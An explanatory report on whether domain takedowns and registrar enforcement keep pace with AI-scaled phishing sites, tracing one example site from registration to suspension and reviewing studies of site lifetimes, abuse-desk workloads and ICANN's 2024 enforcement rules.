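# Can Takedowns and Registrar Enforcement Keep Pace with AI-Scaled Fraud Sites?

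## How a fraud site is put up, found and taken down

A fraud site is a website built to steal login details, card details or money. Many are phishing sites, which pose as an organisation the visitor trusts, such as a bank, a courier or a toll-road operator. *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025), an annual count by the consulting firm Interisle, found more than 1.5 million domain names used for phishing, 38% more than a year earlier.

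No single authority polices fraud sites, so the work falls to the companies that sell domain names, rent out servers, carry messages and write browsers, along with the banks and brands that fraudsters imitate. They can delete a site's pages, suspend its domain name so that the address stops working, or leave the site up and warn people away from it. The first two count as takedowns because they cut the site off for everyone, while a warning protects only the people whose software shows it. Somebody has to notice each site and act on it, and generative AI now lets one person produce convincing sites quickly and cheaply. Whether defenders can keep pace depends on where the work piles up, which is easiest to see by following a single site from start to finish.

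### Putting the site up

Suppose a fraudster wants card numbers from the many people in Britain who are waiting for a parcel. He plans to send a text message about a missed delivery, with a link to a page that asks for a small redelivery fee.

The fraudster starts by buying a domain name, say parcel-redelivery.example, from a registrar, a company that sells such names to the public. (The ending .example is reserved for illustrations and stands in here for an ordinary one like .com or .top.) The registry runs the ending, sets its wholesale terms and publishes the zone file, the master list of working names under that ending. For generic endings (gTLDs), both companies have contracts with ICANN, the body that accredits registrars and sets their duties. Country endings such as .de or .uk have no such contract on abuse and follow local rules.

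A domain name may cost less than a dollar, and few sellers check purchases closely. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study of what draws phishers to particular sellers, describes some exceptions: the Danish registry checks identities, the .eu, .nl and .be registries use machine learning to flag suspicious names before they go live, and two registrars refuse names containing well-known brands. These are the only defences in the chain that act before the site exists.

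The fraudster next needs hosting, a computer that delivers the page to visitors. One option is to rent a server and put a content delivery network in front of it. This service relays pages through its own machines and, as a side effect, hides which company hosts them. A cheaper option is a subdomain provider, which lets anyone publish a site under the provider's own domain, often for free. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) gives usps-tracking-service.blogspot.com as an example. Subdomains also attract fraudsters because companies trust base domains like pages.dev and extend that trust to the sites under them, according to Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2026* (2026). Another cheap option is to break into someone else's website and hide the page there, which complicates the defence considerably.

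The page comes from a phishing kit, ready-made software that criminals rent. The British consumer organisation Which? describes one called Magic Cat, which costs little more than £100 a week and comes with hundreds of copycat templates, including ones for the couriers Evri and Royal Mail. Its users are thought to have collected details of 884,000 cards in seven months.

The fraudster then needs visitors, and can reach them by text message. Mobile networks can scan ordinary SMS texts for suspicious links and block them. They cannot do this for Apple's iMessage or for RCS, the newer messaging standard on Android phones, because both encrypt messages and send them over the internet. The cybercrime news site Krebs on Security (2025) reported that scam messages sent this way reach nearly every target until Apple or Google suspends the sending accounts. Stopping these messages therefore depends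 on Apple and Google rather than the phone networks.

Finally, the fraudster needs a way to turn card numbers into money. When a victim types in a card number, the fraudster tries to add the card to a mobile wallet on their own phone. The bank texts its customer a one-time code, and the fake page asks for it. If the victim enters the code, the fraudster can finish adding the card and spend with it. The bank could stop the fraud outright at this step. Security executives at several banks outside the United States told Krebs on Security that they had given up texted codes and now make customers log in to the bank's app before linking a card to a wallet. Unusually, this defense works as well against ten thousand fake courier sites as against one.

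The Swiss security firm Prodaft watched one phishing site collect 30 card records from 550 victim interactions in a week, Krebs on Security reported.

### Finding it

Most recipients ignore the message. One recognises it as a scam and forwards it to 7726, the free reporting number that British phone operators run. Another reports it to the courier.

The basic steps for finding and removing a fraud site have stayed the same for almost twenty years. Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, described how reports go to the impersonated company or to collators, organisations that gather phishing reports. Somebody checks that the site is fraudulent. Its address then goes onto blocklists, and a separate removal request goes to whoever hosts the page or sold the domain name.

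Blocklists work faster and don't need the cooperation of the fraudster's host or registrar. Google Safe Browsing is on by default in Chrome and warns users before a listed site loads. But the site stays up, and visitors whose browser, mail system or network uses a different list can still reach it. ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee, which advises on technical risks, warned in a 2021 report that blocklists catch innocent sites, go out of date quickly and become hard to maintain as they grow.

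A takedown request needs evidence, usually the full address of the page and a screenshot. But Prodaft found that the links in these parcel and toll messages often work only once, or redirect according to the device that opens them. A registrar employee who clicks the link on an office computer may therefore see nothing wrong and reasonably close the case.

### Taking it down

Each company in the chain controls a different switch.

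| Who | What it can switch off | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The pages, or the server they sit on | The domain name, which the fraudster can point at another server |
| Registrar | Any domain it sold, with everything under it | A single page or subdomain |
| Registry | Any domain under its ending, with everything under it | A single page or subdomain |
| Subdomain provider | One customer's account and address | Copies of the page elsewhere |
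| Blocklist operator | Visits by people whose software uses the list | The site itself |
| ICANN | A registrar's accreditation or a gTLD registry's contract | Any individual site |

For parcel-redelivery.example, the natural target is the domain. The registrar suspends it by setting a status code called clientHold, which instructs the registry not to activate the name in the domain name system, the directory that turns names into numerical addresses. The French registry Afnic explains that "client" here means the registrar, which is the registry's client. A registry can also set serverHold on its own authority, and ICANN's *EPP Status Codes* notes that server codes take precedence over client codes. Under either code, the browser cannot find the site's address and shows an error.

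The fake page may still be on its server, though. The gTLD Registries Stakeholder Group's *Combatting DNS Abuse* (2021), a guide for registries, notes that visitors could reach it by typing the server's numerical address. Few victims will do that, and the more practical risk is that the fraudster connects a new domain name to the same server, so a thorough defender also goes after the hosting. The guide advises against deleting the domain, because deletion is irreversible and somebody can register the name again for the same use.

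ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations in the Registrar Accreditation Agreement*, an advisory on contract rules that took effect in April 2024, includes an example much like our site. A domain bought five days earlier by a new customer hosts only a fake bank login, and someone is sending out the link by text and email. The registrar investigates and sets clientHold within two business days of the report. That timing is only an illustration, since the contract requires "prompt" action without setting a deadline in hours. The contract covers a defined list of abuses (phishing, malware, botnets, pharming, and spam that delivers any of these), and a fake shop that never sends the goods fits that list less clearly than a fake bank does.

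A report may also pass through several companies before one of them acts. The 2021 committee report describes a chain from registry to registrar to reseller to hosting provider, with 24 hours for each and an outer limit of 96 hours. Seven members of the committee dissented. They wrote that, according to phishing studies, action is effective only within a few hours, and that registries should feel free to suspend a maliciously registered domain, one bought to commit fraud, without waiting for the registrar. For a site like ours, the dissenters have the stronger argument. Nobody uses parcel-redelivery.example for an honest purpose, so suspending it quickly harms no innocent party, provided the evidence is sound.

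### When the domain belongs to somebody else

Instead of buying a domain, the fraudster could break into an established business's website and put the courier page there. ICANN gives an example of this kind too, using an invented car dealership whose domain is three years old. The phishing page is on one franchisee's subdomain, but the company's email and the other franchisees' sites depend on the same domain, so suspending it would take them down along with the fraud. The registrar therefore tells the owner about the page and sets a deadline for removing it. The owner or the host has to clean the site, because the registrar has no access to the files.

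The messaging service Telegram suffered a large-scale accident of this kind. Domain Incite, a trade news site, reported that the .me registry had apparently put t.me, the domain Telegram uses for short links, on serverHold, breaking millions of links and affecting as many as a billion users. The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 (2026) compares suspension to "damming a river to catch a few fish" and worries that governments will use it against speech they dislike. The comparison applies well to a hacked newspaper or a large platform, but poorly to a five-day-old domain that hosts only a fake login page.

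The same problem is worse with subdomain providers. If a registrar suspended the base domain of a free hosting service, it would cut off every customer, so in practice only the provider can remove a single fraudulent account. But hosting companies and content delivery networks are outside ICANN's contracts, as ICANN's committee noted, and the 2024 rules do not bind them.

Fraudsters buy most of the domains they use, which helps defenders. Lim and colleagues examined 690,502 phishing domains that blocklists had recorded between July 2021 and October 2024, and classed 66.1% as maliciously registered. Interisle's 2025 study put the share at 77%, and *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) put it at about three quarters in recent years. The last figure is probably too low, because Strutt and Piscitello treat any domain they cannot show to be malicious as compromised. But these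 are shares of domains, and a hosting platform counts as one domain however many fraudulent pages it carries. Lim and colleagues removed such platforms before classifying the rest. The share of fraudulent pages that a registrar could suspend without disrupting legitimate sites must therefore be smaller than these percentages suggest.

Telling whether a domain was bought for abuse or compromised takes judgement and time. The domain's age helps, since the committee observed that a domain less than about 96 hours old is unlikely to have much legitimate use. CircleID's *ICANN’s New Data Sharpens the Picture of DNS-abuse Enforcement* (2026) reported that ICANN's public enforcement figures now separate the two kinds of domain. This should make it easier to see how registrars treat each.

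### What it would mean for the defences to break down

Takedown has never stopped phishing. In 2007 Moore and Clayton concluded that removing sites reduced the damage but happened too slowly to prevent losses, so the fact that there are still victims today does not by itself show that AI has overwhelmed takedown. There are three ways to check whether matters get worse as sites multiply.

One way to tell whether takedowns are keeping pace is to see whether fraud sites' lifetimes lengthen. A site's lifetime is how long it stays reachable, and the figure is meaningful only with a stated start (such as registration, first message or first report) and a stated end. If a person must read each report, and reports arrive faster than people can clear them, a queue forms and every site in it stays up longer.

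Another test is whether coverage falls. Coverage is the share of fraud sites, or of visits to them, that blocklists catch. It could fall while lifetimes hold steady if new sites appear faster than anyone spots them. Coverage is hard to measure because a site that nobody finds is also missing from the total.

The defences can pass both of those checks while the total number of victims still rises, so the third test is whether it does. If each site collects as many card records as the one Prodaft watched, a hundred sites collect 3,000 a week and a thousand collect 30,000, even if every registrar responds as fast as before and every blocklist catches the same share. Whether the total rises depends on whether the additional sites bring additional visitors. A fraudster who spreads the same million messages over ten times as many domains multiplies the work for registrars but may not gain any new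 victims.

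## How long fraud sites stay online

It is hard to check whether fraud sites now stay online for longer. Studies give typical figures of five and a half hours, twenty hours and more than two weeks. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because each study timed a different part of a site's life.

### The 2007 measurement

Later work on takedown speed builds on Moore and Clayton, who spent eight weeks in early 2007 measuring how long phishing sites stayed online. They took addresses from PhishTank, a public service where volunteers report and confirm phishing pages, and had a program visit each page every half hour. They measured each site's lifetime from when PhishTank received the report until the page vanished or changed. A change counted as a removal because phishing pages then stayed the same while they were live. If a site timed out, the program kept trying for at least 48 hours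 so that a brief outage didn't count as a removal.

They followed 1,695 ordinary phishing sites this way. The mean lifetime was 62 hours, but the median was 20. About 57% of the sites were gone within a day of the report, 28% lasted more than two days, and one stayed online for over seventeen weeks.

Two gaps in the method bias these figures in opposite directions. The measured lifetimes exclude the time before anyone reported the site, so real lifetimes were longer. Moore and Clayton also left out the many sites that were already offline when the program first checked, because they couldn't tell a removed phishing page from a mistyped address. Excluding these sites, which were the quickest to be removed, makes the typical lifetime look longer than it was.

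The researchers also estimated how many more people fall victim for each extra day a site stays online. Some of the hacked web servers published visitor statistics, which were detailed enough to track twenty phishing sites day by day. On the day a site was reported, an average of 21 people reached the page that thanks visitors for submitting their details, and another 15 reached it the next day. The researchers also read 414 responses that phishers had left on open servers, and found that 200 looked genuine and the rest were obvious fakes. They therefore halved the 36 visitors to estimate 18 victims for a site removed within a day of being reported. They estimated 8 more victims for each day after that, so a site that lasts the mean 62 hours would have about 30.

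Twenty sites is a small sample for an average. One site, excluded because some of its data was missing, drew more than 500 responses in a single day.

### Why a few sites last for weeks

The mean is three times the median because a minority of sites last a very long time. Moore and Clayton found that the lifetimes fit a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the lifetimes follow the familiar bell curve. Two numbers describe it: μ (mu), the average of the logarithms, and σ (sigma), their spread. With time in hours, μ was 3.01 and σ was 1.47. The rest follows from these:

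- The median is e^μ = e^3.01, or about 20 hours.
- The mean is e^(μ + σ²/2) = e^(3.01 + 1.08), or about 60 hours.
- The logarithm of 48 hours is 3.87, which lies (3.87 − 3.01) / 1.47 = 0.59 standard deviations above the average. About 28% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so about 28% of sites outlast two days.

All three agree closely with what the program recorded. By the same arithmetic, only about 7% of sites last more than a week, but they account for half of all the hours that phishing sites spend online. If defenders removed every site by the end of its first week and changed nothing else, the mean would fall from 60 hours to about 42, while the median would stay at 20. Judging takedowns by the median alone would therefore miss the improvement. The mean matters more because victims arrive at a steady 8 a day, so their number depends on the total hours that sites spend online.

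Moore and Clayton suggested that site lifetimes follow a lognormal curve because removal depends on several independent conditions. Somebody has to notice the site, the host may or may not have dealt with phishing before, and the bank may or may not have a working relationship with police in the right country. Lifetimes follow this curve when such conditions multiply the delay.

In a made-up example, a site would ordinarily last 20 hours, but each of four circumstances is equally likely to halve or double that time. The site lasts 75 minutes if all four halve it and 320 hours, or nearly two weeks, if all four double it. The median is still 20 hours, but the mean rises to 49, and the spread of the logarithms is 1.39, close to the 1.47 that the researchers measured. Each circumstance changes the time by only a factor of two, but the effects multiply. If the delays added up instead, good and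 bad luck would tend to cancel out, and most sites would last about the same time.

They didn't test this explanation directly, but some of their other results fit it. When phishers began using the free web host alice.it in April 2007, none of their sites came down until early May, after which removals became much faster. The imitated company also seems to matter. Fakes of Capital One and NatWest lasted around 12 hours on average, and fakes of Citibank lasted more than four days, though some of that gap may come from where the phishers hosted them.

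Fraudsters can also deliberately keep their sites online longer. One gang, known as rock-phish, pointed its domain names at a pool of hijacked computers. If a host cleaned up one machine, the names switched to another. The gang's domains lasted 95 hours on average, and those using a later version of the method, which rotated through hundreds of machines a week, lasted 196 hours. To take down such a site, defenders had to suspend the domain or remove every machine behind it. Moore and Clayton found almost no correlation between the days when domains came down and the days when machines did, which suggests that registrars and hosting companies were barely coordinating.

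Old phishing sites are still worth removing, because many are still being advertised. Moore and Clayton worked with Henry Stern to check whether long-lived sites had been forgotten, using spam records from the security company Cisco IronPort. *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites* (2009), a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that fresh spam was advertising 75% of the phishing sites still alive after a week and around 60% of those still alive after a month.

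### What newer studies find

The closest modern equivalent is *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025), which used 286,237 phishing addresses collected over five months from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body that pools reports from banks, security firms and internet providers. Its program was also meant to visit each address every 30 minutes, and it stopped checking after three failures in a row. The median lifetime after listing was 5.5 hours and the mean was 54 hours.

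The typical site now disappears in just over a quarter of the time it took in 2007, while the mean lifetime has hardly changed. The comparison is loose because the two sets of reports come from different feeds, and because Moore and Clayton merged duplicate addresses for the same site, whereas the newer count includes each address separately.

The mean of 54 hours is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other numbers. The program made 2.7 million visits, an average of fewer than ten per address. At two visits an hour, that covers less than five hours of each site's life. Lee and colleagues also give separate means for addresses that did and didn't appear on Google's blocklist, 56 and 36 hours, and weighting these by the size of each group gives about 40. The median is safer to rely on. Some sites do last much longer, including one fake Microsoft page that stayed up for 38 days, but it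 is uncertain exactly how common they are.

Fake courier pages, like the one in the parcel example, go offline especially quickly. Half of those imitating Evri, the US Postal Service (USPS) or DHL were gone within two hours of being listed, compared with almost nine hours for pages imitating Facebook. Yet the mean for Evri pages was 74 hours, the highest of the ten leading brands compared.

These short lifetimes can't all be credited to takedowns. For the brands that phishers copied most, Lee and colleagues looked at how some 90,000 domains had failed. In 67% of cases the name no longer led to any server, as would happen after a registrar suspended it. In another 27% the server answered that the page didn't exist. A hosting company might have deleted the page, or a fraudster might have done so after collecting enough card numbers, and a program that only visits the site can't tell which.

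In the same study, Lee and colleagues compared successive screenshots of each site and counted how often the page looked different. Sites that changed once had a median lifetime of 1.93 hours, while those that changed more than 100 times had a median of 17 days. They conclude that changing the page helps a site escape detection.

These figures are weak evidence for that claim, though it may be true. With a screenshot every half hour, a site must stay online for at least 50 hours to register 100 changes. A site that goes offline after two hours can't reach that count, however well its owner disguises it, so at least part of the gap comes from the method of counting. Testing whether the changes help would require comparing sites that had all survived to the same age, to see whether those that had changed more by then went on to last longer.

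Lim and colleagues timed domains rather than pages, measuring from registration to detection, meaning the first appearance on a blocklist. They found registration dates for about three quarters of their phishing domains. For maliciously registered domains, the median was 16.3 days and the mean was 206 days, so this distribution has an even longer tail than the lifetimes do. For hacked domains, the median was 86 days. This was longer, as expected, because it includes the time between the legitimate owner's registration and the hack.

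The median was 1.4 days for fake USPS domains and 440 days for fake Microsoft domains. The Microsoft figure probably overstates how long phishing pages ran unnoticed. Almost half of the Microsoft domains were hacked, compared with a tenth of the USPS domains, and others may have sat idle before their owners used them for phishing.

Phishing domains overall stayed in the registries' zone files for an average of 11.5 days after detection. Those that closely resembled a brand's own domain, for instance through a misspelling or an added hyphen, stayed for 23 days.

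The most recent large dataset comes from *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026). It covers 1.52 million domains that first appeared between January and May 2026 on VirusTotal, a service that checks addresses with many security scanners. At least five scanners flagged each domain as malicious. The median domain was 60 days old when VirusTotal first recorded it, and a tenth were older than 403 days. Only 7.4% appeared there within a day of registration, and 29.9% within a week.

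The difference between the earlier figure of 16.3 days and the later 60 doesn't show that detection has become slower in the age of AI. Mashood and Nabeel included domains that spread malware or control infected computers, which may follow a different timetable from phishing. They also classed almost any domain under three years old as the attacker's own, so a legitimate two-year-old site that had been hacked would raise the median. And a domain's age at detection doesn't measure how long it had been doing harm.

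### One site, several clocks

All of these figures could describe a single site. Suppose a fraudster buys parcel-redelivery.example on 1 March, leaves it idle, and sends out text messages at 9 a.m. on 17 March. A phishing feed lists the site at 2 p.m. that day, and the page stops loading at 7:30 p.m. The registrar suspends the domain on 28 March.

This site's page disappeared five and a half hours after the site was listed. The site was detected 16 days after the domain was registered, and the domain stayed active for another 11 days. None of these measurements shows how long people could enter their card details, which was ten and a half hours. The two weeks in March when the site was idle harmed nobody. The last 11 days were riskier, because a fraudster can put a new page on the same domain until the registrar acts.

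Some domains are removed too quickly to appear in the usual records. ICANN shares copies of the gTLD zone files once a day, so a domain registered and removed between two copies appears in neither. In *DarkDNS*, Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues (2024) searched for such domains in the public logs of newly issued security certificates. Between November 2023 and January 2024 they confirmed 42,358 of them, more than half of which were gone within six hours of registration. The real number is certainly higher, because the method caught only a third of the short-lived domains in the full records of one European country's registry.

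According to Sommese and colleagues, the most likely reason for a domain to be removed this early is fraud. For example, a registrar may receive evidence of abuse or spot a suspicious payment and remove the name immediately. These removals are the defenders' fastest successes, but studies that rely on daily zone files miss them.

The way researchers select domains can also hide slow takedowns. Nosyk and colleagues included only domains that a registrar or registry had suspended within a month of their appearing on a blocklist. That was reasonable for a study of where phishers buy domains, but it excludes domains that stayed active long after being blocklisted.

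| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Clayton | Report to PhishTank | Page vanishes or changes | Median 20 hours |
| Lee and colleagues | APWG listing | Three failed visits in a row | Median 5.5 hours |
| Lim and colleagues, detection | Registration | First blocklist entry | Median 16.3 days (maliciously registered domains) |
| Lim and colleagues, removal | First blocklist entry | Domain leaves the zone file | Mean 11.5 days (all phishing domains) |
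| Mashood and Nabeel | Registration | First record on VirusTotal | Median 60 days |
| Sommese and colleagues | Registration | Domain stops working | Over half within 6 hours (only domains that lived under a day) |

Only the top two rows are similar enough to compare, and they suggest a trend since 2007 towards faster removal of the typical site. Neither can show how removal times have changed since AI tools became widespread. Finding that out would require repeating the same measurement on the same feed every year.

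### When the victims arrive

The value of a takedown depends on how many more victims the site would have reached. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) counts victims over time using the impersonated company's own web logs. Many phishing pages load a logo or script from the real company's servers, or send the victim to its website afterwards, so the visit appears in those logs. Working with a large financial company, the researchers traced visits to 404,628 phishing addresses from October 2018 to September 2019 and could see which visitors later had their accounts broken into. The method detected about 39% of the known phishing hostnames aimed at that company.

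On average, the first victim visited a phishing site almost nine hours before any phishing feed listed it. The last victim visited a little over twelve hours after the listing, or 21 hours after the first. About 63% of victims had already visited by the time the site was listed.

This limits what takedown can do. Even if every host and registrar had acted at the moment of detection, they would have spared only the remaining third or so. To save more people, defenders would have needed to find the sites sooner. Reports from the people who received the emails weren't much help, since the first arrived an average of 9.6 hours after a campaign began. The old estimate of 18 victims in the first day starts on the day of the report, so it leaves out anyone caught before then.

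The victims were also concentrated in a small share of attacks. Oest and colleagues grouped the addresses by domain and found that the largest 10% of attacks drew 89% of the visitors whom the company could match to a customer account. The biggest attack ran for 259 days on one hacked domain and recorded 145,306 visits. Another recorded 49,627 visits in one day. A prompt takedown would have prevented most of the harm in the long attack, but even a few hours' delay would have allowed much of the harm in the one-day attack.

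Fraud also appears to last longer when attacks are grouped by domain. Victims kept arriving at the average domain for 13.6 days, compared with 21 hours for an individual attack. The researchers saw why when they reported some of the largest attacks themselves. By the time blocklists added the addresses, the attackers had moved their pages to a new subdomain or path on the same server.

Mashood and Nabeel found a similar imbalance in recent data when they counted how often computers had looked up each malicious domain. The median was 493 lookups, while the top 1% had more than 91,000 each. Not every lookup represents a victim, and automated scanners produce many of them, but most malicious domains probably reach few people. Removing the few that reach the most people could therefore matter more than reducing the average time sites stay online by an hour.

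Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of victims since 2020. The existing one covers a single company and attacks traced back to emails, which people may open hours after they arrive. People probably read text messages sooner. If so, a larger share of today's victims may reach a site before anybody has listed it, which would be consistent with the very short lifetimes of fake courier pages.

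The time between theft and loss has probably also shrunk. Oest and colleagues found an average of five days between a victim's visit and the first fraudulent transaction, so a bank that learned of the theft could often still protect the account after the site had gone offline. A fraudster who adds a stolen card to a mobile wallet must do so while the victim is still on the page, before the one-time code expires.

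## What a registrar does with an abuse report

By the time a registrar hears about a phishing site, most of the victims may already have visited it. The registrar can still protect the rest and stop the fraudster from putting new pages on the same domain. Both depend on how quickly the report gets through the abuse desk, the staff who handle complaints about domains the registrar has sold. They can probably judge an easy case in a few minutes, but the report may wait for days before they get to it.

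### From inbox to decision

Suppose the courier reports parcel-redelivery.example at 5 p.m. on a Friday. ICANN requires registrars to offer an email address or web form for abuse reports that can be found from the home page and used without logging in. The registrar must also send a receipt that names the registrar, the domain and the date. The courier can use this receipt if it later complains to ICANN that the registrar did nothing, because complainants must show that they went to the registrar first. In April and May 2024, the first two months of the current rules, ICANN received 1,558 complaints about abuse and closed 1,382 as unactionable, most of them because they lacked this evidence.

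The abuse desk then has to find the report among the other tickets. In April 2026 Reg Levy, a lawyer at the registrar group Tucows, published a breakdown of one registrar's tickets in *SME, weighing in (fork)*, a thread on an ICANN policy mailing list. The registrar, one of four that Levy's team manages, received 98,212 tickets marked as phishing through its web forms in 2025. Only 8,291, about one in twelve, concerned phishing. Levy classed 39,267 as noise. Thousands more came from customers who wanted technical help, asked about buying a domain or disputed who owned one. A clearer form would presumably divert some of these, but until then a person or a program has to read them.

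The registrar next deals with duplicates. A large campaign can produce dozens of reports about one domain, and it makes sense to treat them as a single case. But merging them carelessly can lose evidence, because a later report may contain the only link that still works or describe a page the fraudster added after the host deleted the first.

Next, the desk checks the evidence against ICANN's test, which is whether the information readily available to the registrar is enough to reasonably conclude that someone is using the domain for abuse. If the report lacks a full address or a screenshot, the registrar must still investigate using whatever information it can reasonably obtain, including the account's details and activity, which the courier can't see. So a link that leads to a blank page doesn't necessarily end the case, particularly if the customer opened the account last week.

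The same account details help the desk decide whether a fraudster bought the domain or hacked it. A hacked domain takes longer to deal with. In ICANN's car dealership example, the registrar has three business days to investigate and notify the owner, who then has additional time to remove the page.

ICANN suggests that a registrar that suspends a domain may also lock it against transfer, so that the fraudster can't move it to another registrar and start again. If the registrar rejects the report, it should keep a record of why, since ICANN can ask for an explanation.

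In ICANN's example of a fake bank login, the registrar has two business days from the report to suspend the domain. For the courier's Friday report, that period ends at 5 p.m. on Tuesday, 96 hours later. Half of the phishing pages that Lee and colleagues tracked were gone within five and a half hours of being listed.

Reporting abuse to the registry instead can take even longer. In another of ICANN's examples, which it presents as reasonable conduct, a credit union reports a fake login page to the registry, which reviews the report within two business days and passes it to the registrar with a new deadline. A registrar can also delegate the investigation to a reseller, but it remains responsible for the result.

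Staffing accounts for some of the delay. In the same policy discussion, Ching (2026) assumed that looking up a customer's other domains would take five minutes per confirmed case. If handling an ordinary report took as long, the 432,796 reports that the sister registrars Namecheap and Spaceship received in 2025 would require about 36,000 hours of work, or roughly twenty full-time employees. That would be a real expense, but a feasible one for companies managing 27 million domains. Weekends, handovers and the time others are given to reply can easily add more delay than the checking does.

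### What changed in April 2024

Before 2024, registrars already had to investigate and respond to abuse reports. Under the 2024 amendments, a registrar with actionable evidence must also "promptly take the appropriate mitigation action(s)" needed to stop or disrupt the abuse. Registries have a lighter duty, which is either to act themselves or to send the case and its evidence to the registrar.

ICANN declined to define "prompt" in hours because cases differ too much. It expects registrars to show "ongoing attentiveness" in proportion to the harm. It then judges case by case whether they acted quickly enough. A registrar may have to act faster than in the published examples if people are in imminent danger.

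This flexibility makes sense for the hacked dealership, where a strict deadline would push registrars to suspend the domain before investigating. It makes less sense for a domain that a new customer bought five days ago and uses only for a fake login page. ICANN could have set a deadline for clear cases like this and left the rest open. Without one, a slow registrar can offer a separate justification for each delay, and ICANN has to rebut them all.

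The contract's 24-hour deadline applies only when a law enforcement agency contacts the registrar directly, according to CircleID's *The Reporting Gap*. For reports from anyone else, the standard is "promptly". People often assume that the 24 hours apply to every report. The DNS Research Federation's *Are DNS Abuse Mitigation Efforts Keeping Up?* (2025), an early analysis by a British research group, called 24 hours the standard in the amendments and concluded that average response times broke the rules.

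### How ICANN enforces the rules

When ICANN receives a complaint with enough evidence, it asks the registrar what action the registrar took and when. Most cases end at this informal stage, and ICANN reports them only as totals. If the registrar doesn't fix the problem, ICANN publishes a notice of breach, usually gives the registrar about three weeks to comply, and can then suspend or terminate its accreditation.

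Between 5 April 2024 and 5 December 2025, ICANN opened 463 investigations under the new duties but issued only four notices of breach, according to its *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026). CircleID reported close to 530 investigations by April 2026, with more than 480 resolved. In about 66% of these, a registrar or registry acted on the domain, usually by suspending it, and in another 8% it disrupted the abuse by other means.

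CircleID counts the remaining quarter as cases in which nobody stopped the abuse. That may be too harsh, because an investigation can also end when the registrar shows that it met its obligations.

The 530 investigations led directly to action against more than 25,000 domains in two years. The security company Netcraft reported more than ten times as many domains to registrars and registries in 2025 alone. ICANN therefore can't make much difference one domain at a time, and it needs registrars and registries to change how they work.

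Its best example is the .top registry. ICANN's *Responses to the GNSO Council DNS Abuse Small Team* (2025) explained that the .top contract contained no duty to mitigate abuse before the amendments, although .top domains had attracted abuse for years. ICANN sent the registry a notice of breach soon after the new rules took effect. The registry responded by building new systems, which it used to find and deal with over 450,000 malicious domains within a few months, about twenty times as many as ICANN's individual cases had reached by December 2025.

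ICANN is describing the success of its own enforcement here, but a later report by the DNS Research Federation offers some outside support. It listed .top among the registries that had most improved their 24-hour response since September 2024.

A registrar that doesn't want to improve is much harder to deal with. Trustname, an Estonian company, advertised itself as "bulletproof" (Murphy, 2026, *“Bulletproof” registrar gets third ICANN bollocking*). ICANN found that it had closed abuse reports because the sender used a free email service, or for "lack of evidence" without saying what was missing. In February 2026 Trustname carried out a plan to fix this.

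The same problems continued, according to ICANN's 10 June *Notice of Breach of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026). In one case, Trustname had already established that a customer had registered a domain and used it solely for abuse. Instead of suspending the domain, the company warned the customer that suspension could follow within three business days and told them to be "fully ready for domain migration".

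Sixteen days later, ICANN sent a second notice about domains that imitated financial institutions and a government tax agency. The abuse reports had included the page addresses, the names of the impersonated organisations and screenshots of the fake logins. Trustname asked for evidence the reporter had already supplied. It suspended the domains after ICANN contacted it, several weeks after the first reports.

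ICANN sent a third notice on 16 July and a fourth on 26 August, then terminated Trustname's accreditation the next day, effective 11 September. That was almost seven months after the February plan. Over roughly the same period, the median share of Trustname's domains reported for phishing rose from about 0.7% in January to about 10% in August, according to CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate*. Fraudsters may have been drawn to a registrar publicly known to be slow, though the figures can't prove it.

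When ICANN terminates a registrar, it transfers the registrar's domains to another accredited company. The termination doesn't suspend the fraudulent domains, so the new company has to deal with any abuse.

ICANN still rarely terminates a registrar over abuse. Its *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026) for April lists eleven terminations that month, following breaches that mainly concerned unpaid fees. Two of the ten breach notices ICANN sent registrars in 2025 cited a failure to mitigate abuse.

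The new duty also doesn't cover every kind of fraud. In January 2026 ICANN sent a notice over reports involving nearly 20,000 domains allegedly tied to investment and cryptocurrency scams. ICANN had to use the older duty to investigate, because these scams fell outside the amendments' definition of abuse. This appears to be the notice to the Bulgarian registrar MainReg described in *Half of registrar's domains are abusive, ICANN says* (Murphy, 2026).

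### How quickly domains go offline

ICANN sees only the abuse that reaches it as a case, so its case numbers can't show how the industry as a whole responds. GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for the governments that advise ICANN, quotes a statement in which ICANN's own board acknowledged this limit of the numbers.

The DNS Research Federation tried to measure more broadly how quickly registrars and registries disable reported domains, using about 10,000 phishing and malware reports a day. They disabled an average of 13% of the domains within 24 hours in September 2024 and 20% by early 2025. The share disabled within seven days rose faster, from 20% to about 55%.

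These figures measure time from when a malicious address appears on a blocklist, so they don't show how quickly a registrar acts on an abuse report. The registrar may not have received one. The study also counts only actions that disable the whole domain. If a registrar correctly leaves a hacked business's site online and gets the owner to delete the fake page, the domain counts as unmitigated.

The figures are lower still because the study counts a domain once for every day on which somebody reports it. Suppose one registrar suspends a domain a few hours after its first report, and another suspends a domain a few hours after the last of nine daily reports. Half of the domains would have gone offline within a day of first being reported. But the study would record ten reports, two of which led to suspension within 24 hours, and the rate would be 20%.

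The NetBeacon Institute, which also studies domain abuse, found monthly mitigation rates of 80% to 90%. It allowed 30 days, counted each domain once in that time, and included action by hosting companies. Both sets of results could be right, because most reported abuse may end within a month even though registrars and registries disable only a minority of the domains within a day.

In the DNS Research Federation's data, registries carried out 64% of the suspensions that came within a day, even though their contract lets them refer cases to registrars instead. Registrars overtook registries only at the 90-day mark. Even that may overstate the registrars' role, since the study credits them when a domain passes its expiry date, which can happen without anyone having read a report.

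Registrars also vary widely around the average. The DNS Research Federation's earlier analysis found that most registrars with at least 50 reported domains had a 24-hour rate below 10%, while some others were consistently faster. The Federation considered it too early to credit the contract amendments with the overall improvement.

### Why most reports go unconfirmed

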